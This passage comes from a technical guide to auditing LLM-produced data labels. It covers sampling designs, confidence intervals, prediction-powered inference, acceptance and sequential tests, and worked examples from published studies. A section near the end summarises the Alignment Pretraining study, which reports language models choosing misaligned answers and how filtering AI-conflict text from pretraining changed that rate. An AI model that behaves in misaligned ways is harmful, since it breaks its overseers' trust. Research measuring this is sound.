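| Web pages | 80% | 190 (95%) | 76.0 points |
| Research papers | 15% | 180 (90%) | 13.5 points |
| Scanned documents | 5% | 140 (70%) | 3.5 points |

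The overall accuracy is 93%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. A simple random sample of 600 would have reduced the margin to 2.0 points, but it would have included only about 30 scanned documents. If 21 of those 30 were labelled correctly, the interval for accuracy on scanned documents would run from 52% to 83%. The actual sample had 200 scanned documents, of which 140 were labelled correctly, so the interval runs from 63% to 76%.

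If the team only wants a better overall figure, it can divide the checks among the strata in proportion to their size. The results then need no reweighting, and the figure is usually a little more precise than one from a simple random sample. Webber notes that the gain is greater when the strata differ more from one another, and that strata where the measured share is near 50% should get extra checks because their results vary most.

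This suggests splitting the 950,000 unflagged documents by the classifier's score, since most of the missed ones probably scored just below the threshold. But the benefit is limited. Suppose 50,000 documents are close to the threshold and 900,000 are far below it. If the experts check 500 of the distant ones and find none on topic, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 5,400 missed documents there.

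### How many items each subgroup needs

When every subgroup has to meet a limit, each needs a sample large enough for its own interval. Israel passes on a rule of thumb from survey research of at least 100 for each major subgroup and 20 to 50 for each minor one. Another rule he cites, that 30 to 200 are enough, applies to shares between 20% and 80%, and label accuracy is usually higher than that. The Wilson intervals show what these numbers allow when 90% of the checked labels are right:

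| Items checked in the subgroup | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 500 | 87% to 92% |

Thirty items can reveal a severe problem, such as a source on which most labels are wrong, but can't show that a subgroup meets a limit anywhere near 90%. For the subgroups that matter most, 200 items is a more realistic minimum. Ten such subgroups need 2,000 items, and there is still a 40% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value. It is therefore worth limiting the list to subgroups for which a failure would change what the team does.

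### Duplicates and items from one source

The formulas so far treat each checked item as independent evidence. That holds for a simple random sample from the whole dataset, but teams often pick a few websites, hospitals or data files and check several items from each. Labels on items from the same source tend to be right or wrong together, because the items share a layout, a writing style or a scanner, so the tenth page checked from a website adds less information than the first.

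The usual correction calculates an effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of items from each source and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. It is 0 if items from the same source are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the labeller gets each source entirely right or entirely wrong. Take 500 pages made up of 10 from each of 50 websites. If ρ is 0.3, they are worth 500 / 3.7, or 135 independent pages, and the interval around 90% accuracy widens from 87–92% to 84–94%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 50. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* makes this kind of adjustment by replacing n in the Wilson formula with a different sample size. Peng and colleagues allowed for the same effect in their regressions by treating changes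 to the same software project as related.

The same problem affects verifiers. If 500 marked answers are four attempts at each of 125 problems, one faulty answer key can cause four errors.

A simple random sample avoids the problem only for the dataset it came from. If one website supplied half the pages, about half the sample will come from that website, and the audit will correctly describe the existing labels. But the audit will be a much weaker guide to how accurately the pipeline will label next month's pages, which may come from other websites.

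The team should remove duplicates before drawing the sample. Exact copies have a correlation of 1, and a sample of 500 pages that includes 100 copies of the same cookie notice covers only 401 different pages. The sample's accuracy figure is fair if the copies stay in the training data, but it won't describe the final dataset if the team removes them later. The team should also look for copies of tuning items, because a page that the experts used to write a rule is still tuning data when it appears under another address.

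### A random sample with doubtful cases added

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, combined a random sample with a targeted one. They studied how developers change their own copies of published agent skills, which are packages of instructions that a language-model agent loads for particular kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 1,220 records of these changes, giving each record all the labels that applied from a list of 46 and stating its confidence in each label.

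The researchers used the sample-size formula with a margin of error of 5 percentage points and an assumed proportion of 50%. Correcting for the dataset's size of 1,220 records reduced the sample from 385 to 293. They also wanted to check all 35 records with a low-confidence label. Ten were already in the random sample, so the researchers added the other 25, for a total of 318.

In the random sample, the auditors mostly added labels that the model had left out (136 added, 30 removed), whereas in the 25 extra records they mostly removed labels (25 removed, 2 added). Across both parts, they removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence labels, so low confidence was a good sign that a label was wrong.

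Wu and colleagues calculated precision and recall from the 293 random records alone. Precision was 95.9% (interval 94.2% to 97.1%) and recall was 83.9% (interval 81.2% to 86.2%). Including the 25 doubtful records would have lowered precision to roughly 93%, because they were a much larger share of the audit than of the dataset. Checking them was still worthwhile because the researchers could correct them.

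Wu and colleagues call the precision an upper bound because the auditors saw the model's labels while they worked. The recall may be too high for the same reason. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they were calculated as if each label were independent. The records had about 2.5 labels each, and labels on the same record probably tend to be right or wrong together. The sample of 293 records is also too small to check the rarer labels. One group of labels, for added safety instructions, applied to under 2% of records, so only about five would be in the random sample.

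### A sample spread over decades and genres

The other common design calculates the sample size from an assumed accuracy and a chosen margin of error. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, the corpus-linguistics project that paid $104 for 143,933 classifications, used this design. GPT-5 sorted 99,406 lines of historical American text by whether "consider" expresses a judgement, as in "they consider him intelligent", then sorted the 44,527 lines where it did by their grammar. The researchers assumed 96% accuracy and chose a margin of 1 point, which gave samples of 1,454 and 1,428 lines. The first dataset is more than twice the size of the second, but its sample is only 26 lines larger.

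Each sample covered about 85 combinations of decade and genre, such as fiction from the 1920s, in proportion to the number of lines in each. GPT-5 was right on 1,440 of the 1,454 lines in the first sample (99.0%, with a Wilson interval of 98.4% to 99.4%) and 1,416 of the 1,428 in the second (99.2%). Recall was easy to measure because lines that expressed a judgement weren't rare. The first sample contained 640 of them, and GPT-5 had found 637. The second sample also caught mistakes from the first step, since nine of its 12 errors were lines that should never have reached the second step.

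Accuracy in the weakest combination of decade and genre was 91.3% for the first task and 87.5% for the second. These are poor estimates of accuracy in the weak spots, because the samples averaged only 17 lines per combination. An accuracy of 87.5% could be one mistake in eight lines, for which the Wilson interval runs from 53% to 98%. The researchers spread the checks evenly over two centuries, and there was no sign that errors clustered in any period. Certifying each combination separately with 100 lines would have taken 8,500 lines for each task, about six times as many as the researchers checked.

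## Getting more information from a few expert labels

An audit normally uses only the automatic labels of the items that experts check. The pipeline has labelled the other items too, and those labels can make some estimates more precise without any extra expert time. Expert labels also provide more information if the experts focus on items that the pipeline probably got wrong.

### Correcting the model's average

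Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, described a general way to combine a few expert labels with many labels from a model. Suppose a team wants to know what share of 100,000 pages is on topic. A model flags 33% of them. Experts label a random 200 pages and find 63 on topic. On the same 200 pages the model flagged 69, because it wrongly flagged 13 and missed 7. The calculation has three steps:

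1. Average the model's labels over all the pages, which gives 33%.
2. Average the difference between the expert's label and the model's over the 200 pages. That is (63 − 69) / 200, or −3 points.
3. Add the two, which gives 30%.

As a formula, with Y for the expert's label and f for the model's (1 for on topic, 0 for off topic),

estimate = average of f over N items + average of (Y − f) over n expert-labelled items.

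Strictly, the first average leaves out the expert-labelled items, but that makes no difference when N is this large.

The experts' labels alone would have given an estimate of 63 / 200, or 31.5%. The method adjusts this estimate because the model flagged 34.5% of the sample but only 33% of all pages, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many on-topic pages.

The variance of the estimate is

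Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n,

and the variance from expert labels alone is Var(Y) / n. The first term is negligible here because N is 100,000. In the second term, Y − f is zero on the 180 pages where the model and the experts agree, so its variance is only 0.099. At 30% prevalence Var(Y) is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, which is 2.1 times as large. The 200 expert labels therefore carry about as much information as 420 would on their own. The 95% interval runs from 25.6% to 34.4%, against 25.1% to 37.9% for the expert labels alone.

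If the team had trusted the model's 33%, the formula for a sample of 100,000 would have given an interval from 32.7% to 33.3%. That interval is narrow, but it estimates the share of pages the model flags, not the share that are on topic.

The method works with a model of any quality, but the expert-labelled items must come from the same collection as the rest, which a simple random sample ensures. As with any audit sample, the team must also not have used these items to build or tune the model. Survey statisticians had long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

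Like the simple interval, this interval is also unreliable when the sample contains no errors. If the experts and the model agree on all 200 pages, the estimated Var(Y − f) is zero and the interval shrinks almost to a point.

### The tuned version

Model labels can make the estimate worse. Suppose only 10% of pages are on topic and the model still agrees with the experts on 90%, with its errors split evenly between false positives and false negatives. Var(Y) is then 0.09 and Var(Y − f) is 0.10, so the 200 expert labels give only as much precision as 180 would without the model.

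Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight, λ (lambda), that sets how far to rely on the model:

estimate = average of Y + λ × (average of f over N items − average of f over the n expert-labelled items).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n / N) × Var(f)),

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two labels rise and fall together. The team estimates it from the expert-labelled items. In the example with 10% prevalence, the best λ is 0.44, and the 200 labels become worth about 250 instead of 180. In the example with 30% prevalence, λ is about 0.75 and the labels are worth about 490 instead of 420.

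Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the tuned estimate is at least as precise as the expert labels alone when the sample is large. With a small sample, the estimate of λ is noisy, so the guarantee is approximate. In their simulations, which used 10,000 model labels and three levels of model error, the tuned method was essentially never worse than either alternative.

### Choosing the number of expert labels

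The saving can be worked out before anyone buys a label. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from m, the number of expert labels that a study would need without a model. For a study meant to detect a difference of size Δ with 80% probability, m is about 7.85 × Var(Y) / Δ². Their formula for the number needed with a model, rearranged, is

n = ½ × (m − N + √((m − N)² + 4 × N × m × (1 − ρ²))),

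where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the model's labels and the experts'. If N is much larger than m, this comes to roughly m × (1 − ρ²), so a model with a ρ² of 0.5 halves the number of expert labels. The same formula works for a chosen margin of error, if m comes from the ordinary sample-size formula.

For yes-or-no labels, ρ² follows from the model's error rates:

ρ² = J² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)),

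where p is the prevalence, q is the share of items the model flags, and J is recall minus the false positive rate, as in the section on tolerable label error. (The factor there for the extra labels that training needs is 1 / ρ².) The table applies this to the labeller from the first section, which has 90% recall and a 2.2% false positive rate:

| Share of pages truly on topic | ρ² | What 200 expert labels are worth |
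|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 | 970 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 690 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 270 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 207 |

The labeller has the same error rates in every row, but when on-topic pages are rare, most of the pages it flags are off-topic, and its flags give the team little information.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in medical data. They planned a study to estimate how common melanoma is in a set of skin photographs, 1.8% of which showed it. The study needed 1,334 confirmed diagnoses without a model and 1,296 to 1,310 with 10,000 model labels, depending on the model, even though the best model had a respectable AUC of 0.83. They also used models to predict blood pressure from age, weight and similar facts. These models had a ρ² of 0.22 to 0.26 and reduced the number of patients needed to estimate average blood pressure from 187 to between 142 and 149.

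Their study of pancreas cells shows that the number of model labels also matters. The best model had a ρ² of 0.98, so the rule of thumb would cut the 785 expert labels to about 16. The plan still required 306 because the model had only 500 cells to label. By the full formula, even a perfect model would have required 285 expert labels.

These formulas are least reliable for very small samples. In simulations with 20 expert labels and a very accurate model, the predicted power was about 10% too high.

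### Why the pipeline's accuracy is harder to sharpen

All these examples estimate how common something is, which the model's labels predict directly. A team auditing a pipeline instead wants to know the share of the pipeline's labels that are right. To use the same method, it needs a prediction for every item of whether the pipeline's label is right. The label itself amounts at best to predicting "right" every time, and a prediction that never varies can't correlate with whether the labels are right, so the gain is zero.

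The team therefore needs something that predicts which labels the pipeline gets wrong, such as a confidence score or a second labeller. Suppose 90% of the pipeline's labels are right, and a second labeller disagrees with 70% of the wrong labels and 7.8% of the right ones. The ρ² between disagreement and error is then 0.29, so 500 expert labels give about as much information as 700 would alone. If the second labeller shares most of the pipeline's mistakes and disagrees with only 30% of the wrong labels, ρ² falls to 0.05 and the 500 labels give about as much information as 525. If the pipeline and the second labeller are the same model with different prompts, the result will probably be closer to the second case.

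Recall has the same difficulty. In the million-document example from the previous section, the uncertainty came from on-topic documents that the labeller had missed, and the labeller had given all 950,000 unflagged documents the same label. A score showing which of these were close to the threshold would help, but only 0.5% of the unflagged documents were on topic, and the table above suggests that gains at such low rates are small unless the score is very good.

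### When experts have labelled much of the data

The advantage of model labels also shrinks as the share of expert-labelled items grows. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework*, measured this on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, which trained annotators had sorted into 20 policy areas. They estimated regression coefficients, such as how much more often bills on health come from Democrats. In each simulation they drew 5,000 bills, had a language model label the topics, revealed the human labels for some of the bills and used those to correct the estimate. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of topic, political variable, model and prompt.

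Uncorrected model labels often gave misleading answers. With GPT-5-nano, the 95% interval contained the true coefficient 78% of the time for the typical combination, and less than 40% of the time for the worst 5% of combinations. After correction with 250 human labels, coverage for the typical combination was 93% for all four models. With 125 labels it was about 90%, slightly below the intended 95%.

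The corrected estimates were clearly more precise than the human labels alone when 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the bills had human labels, but about equally precise at 25%. One reason is that Var(f) / N is no longer negligible when few bills are left for the model to label. Another is that Ludwig and colleagues applied the full correction, equivalent to λ = 1. If the two kinds of label have the same variance, the fully corrected estimate is more precise than the expert labels alone only when ρ is above (1 + n / N) / 2, which is 0.51 with 2.5% of the items labelled and 0.67 with 25%. Tuning λ should make the gain in precision shrink more slowly as the labelled share grows.

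This rarely matters for an audit of millions of training labels, where 500 checked items are a tiny share, but it can for small datasets. The audit of agent skills in the previous section, for example, covered 24% of its 1,220 records.

### Keeping only the labels the model is confident about

Expert labels can also improve the dataset itself. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025; machine-learning conference ICML 2026) gives a method for combining model and expert labels into a dataset with few errors. The team chooses a maximum error rate for the whole dataset, such as 5%. The method guarantees that the probability of exceeding this rate is no greater than a limit the team also chooses, often 5%.

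The model labels every item and gives each label a confidence score. Experts then label a random sample. For each confidence cut-off, the team counts the sample's wrong model labels that score above it, divides by the size of the whole sample, and calculates an upper confidence limit for that share. It then lowers the cut-off as far as it can without the limit passing 5%, keeps the model's labels above the cut-off and sends the other items to the experts.

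Here is an example with 10,000 items and a sample of 500, using a simple normal approximation for the upper limit:

| Keep model labels with confidence of at least | Sampled items kept | Wrong labels among them | Share of the whole sample | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 4 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 300 | 10 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 380 | 17 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 430 | 27 | 5.4% | 7.1% |

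The team sets the cut-off at 80%. Experts label the 24% of items below it, about 2,400. They have already labelled 380 sampled items above it, so the total is about 2,780 expert labels instead of 10,000.

The guarantee still holds when many cut-offs are tested on one sample, even though such testing usually makes the selected cut-off look better than it is (the winner's curse). Lowering the cut-off can only add errors, so the true error rate passes 5% at a single point. The method fails only if the upper limit on the error rate is too low at that point, and the chance of that is at most the chosen risk.

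Candès and colleagues tested the method on datasets that already had expert labels, repeating each experiment 1,000 times with both settings at 5%. The error stayed below 5% in at least 95% of the runs on the four datasets below. A fixed confidence cut-off was less dependable. For headlines on global warming, keeping every label to which GPT-4o gave more than 90% confidence would have saved 63% of the expert labels but left 10.1% of the final labels wrong.

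The last column shows how much a team could save without confidence scores if it already knew the model's error rate and let the model label a random part of the data. For example, a model that is wrong 20% of the time could label a quarter of the items and add errors to 5% of the whole dataset.

| Task | Model | Model's error rate | Expert labels saved | Saved with a random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
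| Political bias of news articles | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 28.1% | 20.2% |
| Misinformation | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 59.6% | 23.1% |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the method, which must use some expert labels to estimate the error rate and leave a margin for chance. Even so, most of the saving on the text tasks seems to come from the 5% allowance, and little from GPT-4o's stated confidence. The image model's scores were much more informative. A newer model with a lower error rate should save more even if its confidence scores are uninformative, and more still if they identify its mistakes.

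A second model can also help. On the political-bias task, GPT-4o alone saved 13.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8.4%. A small routing model, trained on some fully labelled items to choose between the two and to estimate the uncertainty, saved 41.6%.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, though poor scores save fewer expert labels. The sample must be random and the expert labels must be right. The result applies only to the dataset that the team labelled, so next month's pages need a new sample.

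The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes it as dataset-level, so the 5% error limit applies to the average over the expert and model labels together. In the political-bias task, the model labelled 13.8% of the articles, so the guarantee would hold even if 36% of those labels were wrong. The remaining errors are also ones the model made confidently, and they could all fall on one kind of item, so a team still needs the separate limit on systematic errors.

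The method suits datasets of thousands of items better than datasets of millions. Having experts label 24% of a million items at $5 per item would cost $1.2 million.

### Sending disagreements to experts

For larger collections, a team can send experts only the items on which two sources of labels disagree, as the *CLEAR* researchers did with X-ray reports. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used this approach at Amazon to build a test set of 12,726 product descriptions in four languages. Each description is paired with a claim about the product, which is labelled correct if the text supports it, incorrect if the text contradicts it, and unknown if the text does neither. For a laptop stand with a "Silver Finish", the claim that it is silver is correct, the claim that it is black is incorrect, and a claim about its weight is unknown.

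A language model wrote the descriptions to fit labels chosen in advance, but some didn't fit. To find these, the researchers had seven models judge every item with three prompts each and took the majority of the 21 votes. They accepted the 11,310 labels that matched the majority vote. An expert judged the other 1,416 items and found the intended label wrong in 946 (67%). The researchers estimate that 9.5% of all the original labels were wrong, so a random sample of 1,416 items would have contained only about 135 errors.

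To estimate how many mistakes the two sources shared, the researchers also audited 400 of the accepted items:

| Accepted items | Share of accepted items | Audited | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 votes the same | 40.8% | 100 | 0 |
| Some votes different | 59.2% | 300 | 12 (4.0%) |

Weighting the two rows gives an error rate of 0.592 × 4.0%, or 2.4%, for the accepted items. Accepted items make up 88.9% of the dataset, so 2.1% of all labels are wrong if the expert was right about every disagreement. The estimated accuracy is therefore 97.9% (95% interval 96.7% to 99.0%), up from 90.5% before the corrections.

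That interval treats the zero in the first row as exact. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the unanimous labels could be wrong, which would lower the estimate to 96.8% before allowing for any other uncertainty. The first annotator also saw the majority vote while auditing. A second annotator, who didn't see the vote, agreed with the first on 395 of the 400 items and overturned five of the panel's labels, so the vote probably didn't sway the first annotator much. Both annotators were researchers on the project, and a single expert settled the 1,416 disagreements.

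The 267,246 model judgements cost $290.50, or about two cents per product, not counting the experts, who account for most of the cost. At $5 a label, as in the earlier examples, the 1,416 decisions and the 400 audited items would cost $9,080, while having an expert label every item once would cost $63,630.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.36, so by the effective-sample-size formula the 21 judges were equivalent to 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent ones. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of items on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

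The share of judges who agreed was a good guide to where the panel went wrong. The panel's label matched the reference 98.8% of the time when more than 85% of the judges agreed and 65.1% of the time when fewer than half did. The first figure is inflated because accepted items count as right by construction, but a vote share like this is the kind of signal that prediction-powered inference needs to estimate accuracy more precisely.

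## Deciding whether to accept, repair or reject the pipeline

The team has to decide whether to accept, repair or reject the pipeline based on the audit's accuracy figure and the interval around it. Before the experts start, the team should write down the decision rule, the sample size and how often it will look at the results, as well as the limits on label error.

### The acceptance rule

Suppose the labels must be at least 90% accurate. The rule compares the requirement with the whole confidence interval, not just the score:

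- If the whole interval is above 90%, the team accepts the pipeline.
- If the whole interval is below 90%, the team rejects it, which usually means sending it back for repair.
- If the interval contains 90%, the experts label more items.

These are the decisions for four possible results, using the Wilson interval:

| Right labels | Score | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% | Label more |
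| 285 of 300 | 95% | 92% to 97% | Accept |
| 88 of 100 | 88% | 80% to 93% | Label more |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% | Reject |

The first two results have the same score, but after 100 items the true accuracy could still be 89%. The pipeline could be 93% accurate even with the third result, which looks like a failure.

A pipeline needs to be better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing, and how much better depends on the sample size:

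| Items checked | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if truly 90% accurate | If truly 92% accurate | If truly 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 9% | 44% |
| 300 | 19 | 2% | 17% | 88% |
| 500 | 36 | 2% | 29% | 99% |

A team that expects its pipeline to be about 92% accurate should therefore improve it before paying for the audit.

For error rates, the whole interval has to lie below the limit. If there are several limits, the pipeline must meet all of them. Adding limits doesn't make a bad pipeline more likely to pass, because it is still tested against the limit it breaks, but it does make a good pipeline less likely to pass. If a pipeline has a 90% chance of meeting each of five limits, and the results are independent, it meets all five only 59% of the time.

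### The two wrong decisions

In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) borrow acceptance sampling from factory inspection. Inspectors check a sample from a batch and use the result to accept or reject the whole batch. The chance of rejecting a good batch is the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one is the consumer's risk.

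In the worked example on costs, a team that wrongly rejects a good pipeline and starts again pays at most another $13,000 for rules and an audit. If it instead has experts label all 100,000 items, it loses the $487,000 the pipeline would have saved.

The harm from accepting a bad pipeline depends on the number and kind of errors. If the labels are 85% accurate instead of 90% and the errors are random, the 100,000 labels are worth 49,000 perfect ones instead of 64,000. Replacing the missing 15,000 with expert labels would cost $75,000. Systematic errors can do more damage than random errors at the same rate. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, studied the species labels behind biodiversity credits, which pay landowners for conserving wildlife. In records from Kenya, expert checking lowered the diversity score from 8.16 to 4.94. Labelling cattle as lions adds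 a rare species to the record, which changes the score much more than confusing two common species does.

A team can set the two risks separately. For a filter that removes dangerous documents, it makes sense to keep the consumer's risk very low, because the team may notice the missed documents only after an expensive training run. For a filter that removes dull web pages, a higher consumer's risk is fine.

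### Labelling more without raising the error rate

Under the rule, an undecided team labels more items, but checking the result after each batch gives a bad pipeline more chances to pass. Suppose the true accuracy is exactly 90% and the team calculates a 95% interval after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 items, stopping as soon as it can accept. Each check has about a 2.5% chance of a wrong acceptance, but the chance of at least one across the five checks is about 7%.

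The simplest remedy is to decide in advance how many times to look at the results and to use wider intervals. With two planned looks, a 97.5% interval at each keeps the total risk within the original limit. If 95 of the first 100 labels are right, the interval runs from 88% to 98%, so the experts label another 200 items. If 285 of all 300 are right, the interval is 91% to 97% and the team accepts the pipeline.

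A sequential test goes further and looks at the result after every item. The version that Klie and colleagues use comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. The team chooses an error rate it would be happy with, such as 5%, and one it would not accept, such as 10%, and keeps a running total:

- Each wrong label adds ln(0.10 / 0.05), or 0.693, because it is twice as likely at the higher error rate.
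- Each right label adds ln(0.90 / 0.95), or −0.054, because it is slightly less likely at the higher rate.

If both risks are 5%, the team accepts when the total falls to −2.94 and rejects when it rises to 2.94, or ln(0.95 / 0.05). It can accept after 55 checks if all the labels are right. Each wrong label takes about 13 more right ones to offset. On average, the test needs about 160 checks for a pipeline with 5% errors and about 130 for one with 10%. A fixed sample with the same risks needs about 290.

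Sequential testing saves the most checking when the pipeline is clearly good or clearly bad. Klie and colleagues simulated audits of CoNLL 2003, a set of news sentences with the names marked, in which 6.4% of the sentences contain an error. To tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one, a fixed sample needed 585 sentences and the sequential test needed 92 on average. In the IMDB film reviews, 2.0% of the labels are wrong, between the two rates, and the sequential test needed 627 reviews against 682 for the fixed sample. With rates of 2% and 5% and a higher tolerance for risk, it needed 620, about twice the fixed sample's 305. Setting a maximum sample size and adjusting the test's boundaries to match cut these averages to 462 and 155, so a team should always set a maximum.

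Wald's test gives a decision but no usable estimate of the error rate, and it covers only one rate at a time. A team that needs figures for precision, recall and each kind of item can use confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, so the team can check the latest interval after every item and stop whenever it likes.

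Lin and colleagues build their confidence interval from imaginary bets. For each possible error rate, say 12%, one gambler bets that the true rate is higher and another that it is lower. Each starts with $1. If the rate really is 12%, the bets are fair, and each gambler has at most a 1 in 44 chance of ever reaching $44. If either gambler reaches $44, the method rules out 12%. The rates that remain form an interval with 95.5% confidence.

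Their program also uses the checks so far to predict which groups of records contain the most uncertainty, and sends more records from those groups to the experts. It then reweights the results, so poor predictions waste labels but don't bias the estimate. On 33,403 records from Kenya, the program took a median of 603 checks to measure the error rate to within two points, compared with 814 when records were drawn at random. An older confidence sequence took 4,021, and an ordinary interval with a fixed sample would need 1,481. The errors in Kenya were clustered by camera station, which helped the program predict where the uncertainty was. On a set of photographs with corrected labels, the program took 1,394 checks, compared with 748 for the ordinary interval. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a similar approach for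 a stream of texts judged by several language models. The method first requests human labels at a fixed random rate, then uses them to set each new text's chance of getting a human label.

Two planned looks at the data are enough for most audits and are much easier to explain than sequential methods. Sequential methods are worth using when each label is very expensive, as with mathematical proofs.

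### Four rounds of 40 items

Teams often check a small sample, improve the pipeline and check again until the score reaches a pass mark. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) did this in *DynaGuard* for training data for models that judge whether a chatbot has followed a company's written rules. GPT-4o labelled the simulated conversations, judging one rule at a time. In each round, people checked 40 items, and the target was 90% agreement. The team reached it after four rounds and then generated the full dataset.

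Suppose a pipeline is stuck at 85% accuracy. It passes a round if at most 4 of the 40 labels are wrong, and the chance of that is

sum over k from 0 to 4 of C(40, k) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85⁴⁰⁻ᵏ = 26%,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labels are wrong. The chance of passing at least one of four rounds is 1 − 0.74⁴, or about 70%. If the team stops at the first pass, it will probably accept a pipeline that never got any better.

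Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous policies and improved the prompt between rounds of the DynaGuard pipeline, so 70% is not the chance that they wrongly accepted the pipeline, but it does show that the pass was weak evidence. A score of 36 out of 40 has a confidence interval from 77% to 96%, and under the acceptance rule a sample of 40 meets a 90% requirement only if every label is right.

The larger review that followed is much better evidence. Three people divided 743 items from the finished training set between them and checked every chatbot reply against every rule. They agreed with 92.6% of the labels, and kappa was 0.85. The Wilson interval is 90.5% to 94.3%, so the pipeline would pass a 90% requirement on items like these.

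Hoover and colleagues chose 743 harder items rather than a random sample, with a median of 10 rules and 6 conversation turns, compared with 4 and 2 in the whole training set. Accuracy on the whole set is therefore probably higher, and the interval doesn't strictly apply to it. Only one person checked each item, so some of the disagreements may be the reviewers' mistakes.

Requiring a pipeline to pass on every one of several small samples is much safer than testing it on new samples until it passes one. The corpus-linguistics project in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* required more than 95% accuracy on each of three separate samples of 100 lines before GPT-5 labelled the rest. A pipeline that is truly 95% accurate passes one such sample 44% of the time but all three only 8% of the time. Even this stricter test gets looser if the team keeps revising the prompt and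 trying again, so the project's check of the finished labels, on more than 1,400 lines for each task, matters more.

### A term list that catches everything it was built to catch

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a language model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave worse. For one of their models, they used a term list to filter text about AI out of the pretraining data. They removed any document that contained a term such as "Skynet" or "large language model", or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "manipulates".

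To build the list, the researchers labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AI or other non-human intelligence in conflict with people. They designed the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data, and the final version flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

The rule of three does not apply to these 230 documents, because they were not randomly sampled and were used in building the list. If it did apply, finding no misses would put the miss rate below 3 / 230, or 1.3%.

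The researchers designed the term list to catch these 230 documents, so a perfect score on them is close to guaranteed. Even a list made by copying one unusual phrase from each document would catch all 230 and almost nothing else. The documents also came mainly from web pages with science-fiction terms and from collections of writing on AI safety, so they were unlikely to include the kind of document a term list tends to miss, such as a short story about a hostile machine that uses none of the usual words.

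A fresh sample would put an upper limit on the number of relevant documents the list misses. After freezing the list, the team would draw documents at random from the 90.7% that the list didn't flag and have someone judge them. If the team checked 1,000 and found nothing relevant, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of unflagged documents that are relevant, or about 2,700 per million documents in the original data. If the list correctly flagged 20,000 documents per million, its recall would then be at least 20,000 / 22,700, or 88%. This is a weaker result than "230 out of 230", but it applies to the training data.

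Tice and colleagues did not need a tight limit for their experiment. The model trained on filtered data chose the misaligned answer to 31% of one set of questions, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered data. They describe the list used to filter the data as probably unsuitable for production training. It removed, for example, a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking.

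### Repairing the pipeline

If the pipeline fails the audit, the team reads the wrong labels and sorts them by cause. The cause determines the repair:

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A rule matches the wrong text | A rule for "not" also matches "notable" | Fix the rule |
| An earlier step passes on the wrong items | Nine of 12 errors in the corpus project's second task began in the first | Fix the earlier step |
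| The model gets too much at once | GPT-5 became less accurate after about the 100th line of a 200-line batch | Use smaller batches |
| The definition is unclear | Ambiguous policies in DynaGuard | Rewrite the definition or drop the items |
| The input lacks the information | An X-ray report that doesn't mention the fracture | Change the input or drop the subgroup |
| The errors have no pattern | A model gives different answers in different runs | Use a better model, or accept the errors and report them |

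*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* recommends isolating systematic errors and relabelling only the affected items with a better prompt. This doesn't work for random errors, because nothing identifies the items that have them.

The subgroup with the highest error rate may not contribute the most errors. In the earlier example with three sources, scanned documents had a 30% error rate but made up only 5% of the dataset, so they contributed 1.5 points of the 7% overall error rate. Web pages had a 5% error rate and contributed 4 points. If the overall error rate is too high, the team should work on the web pages first. If the scanned documents exceed their own error limit, the team has to fix or drop them anyway. Dropping them raises overall accuracy from 93% to 94.2%, but the model will then not be trained on any scanned documents, which matters if users will give it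 some.

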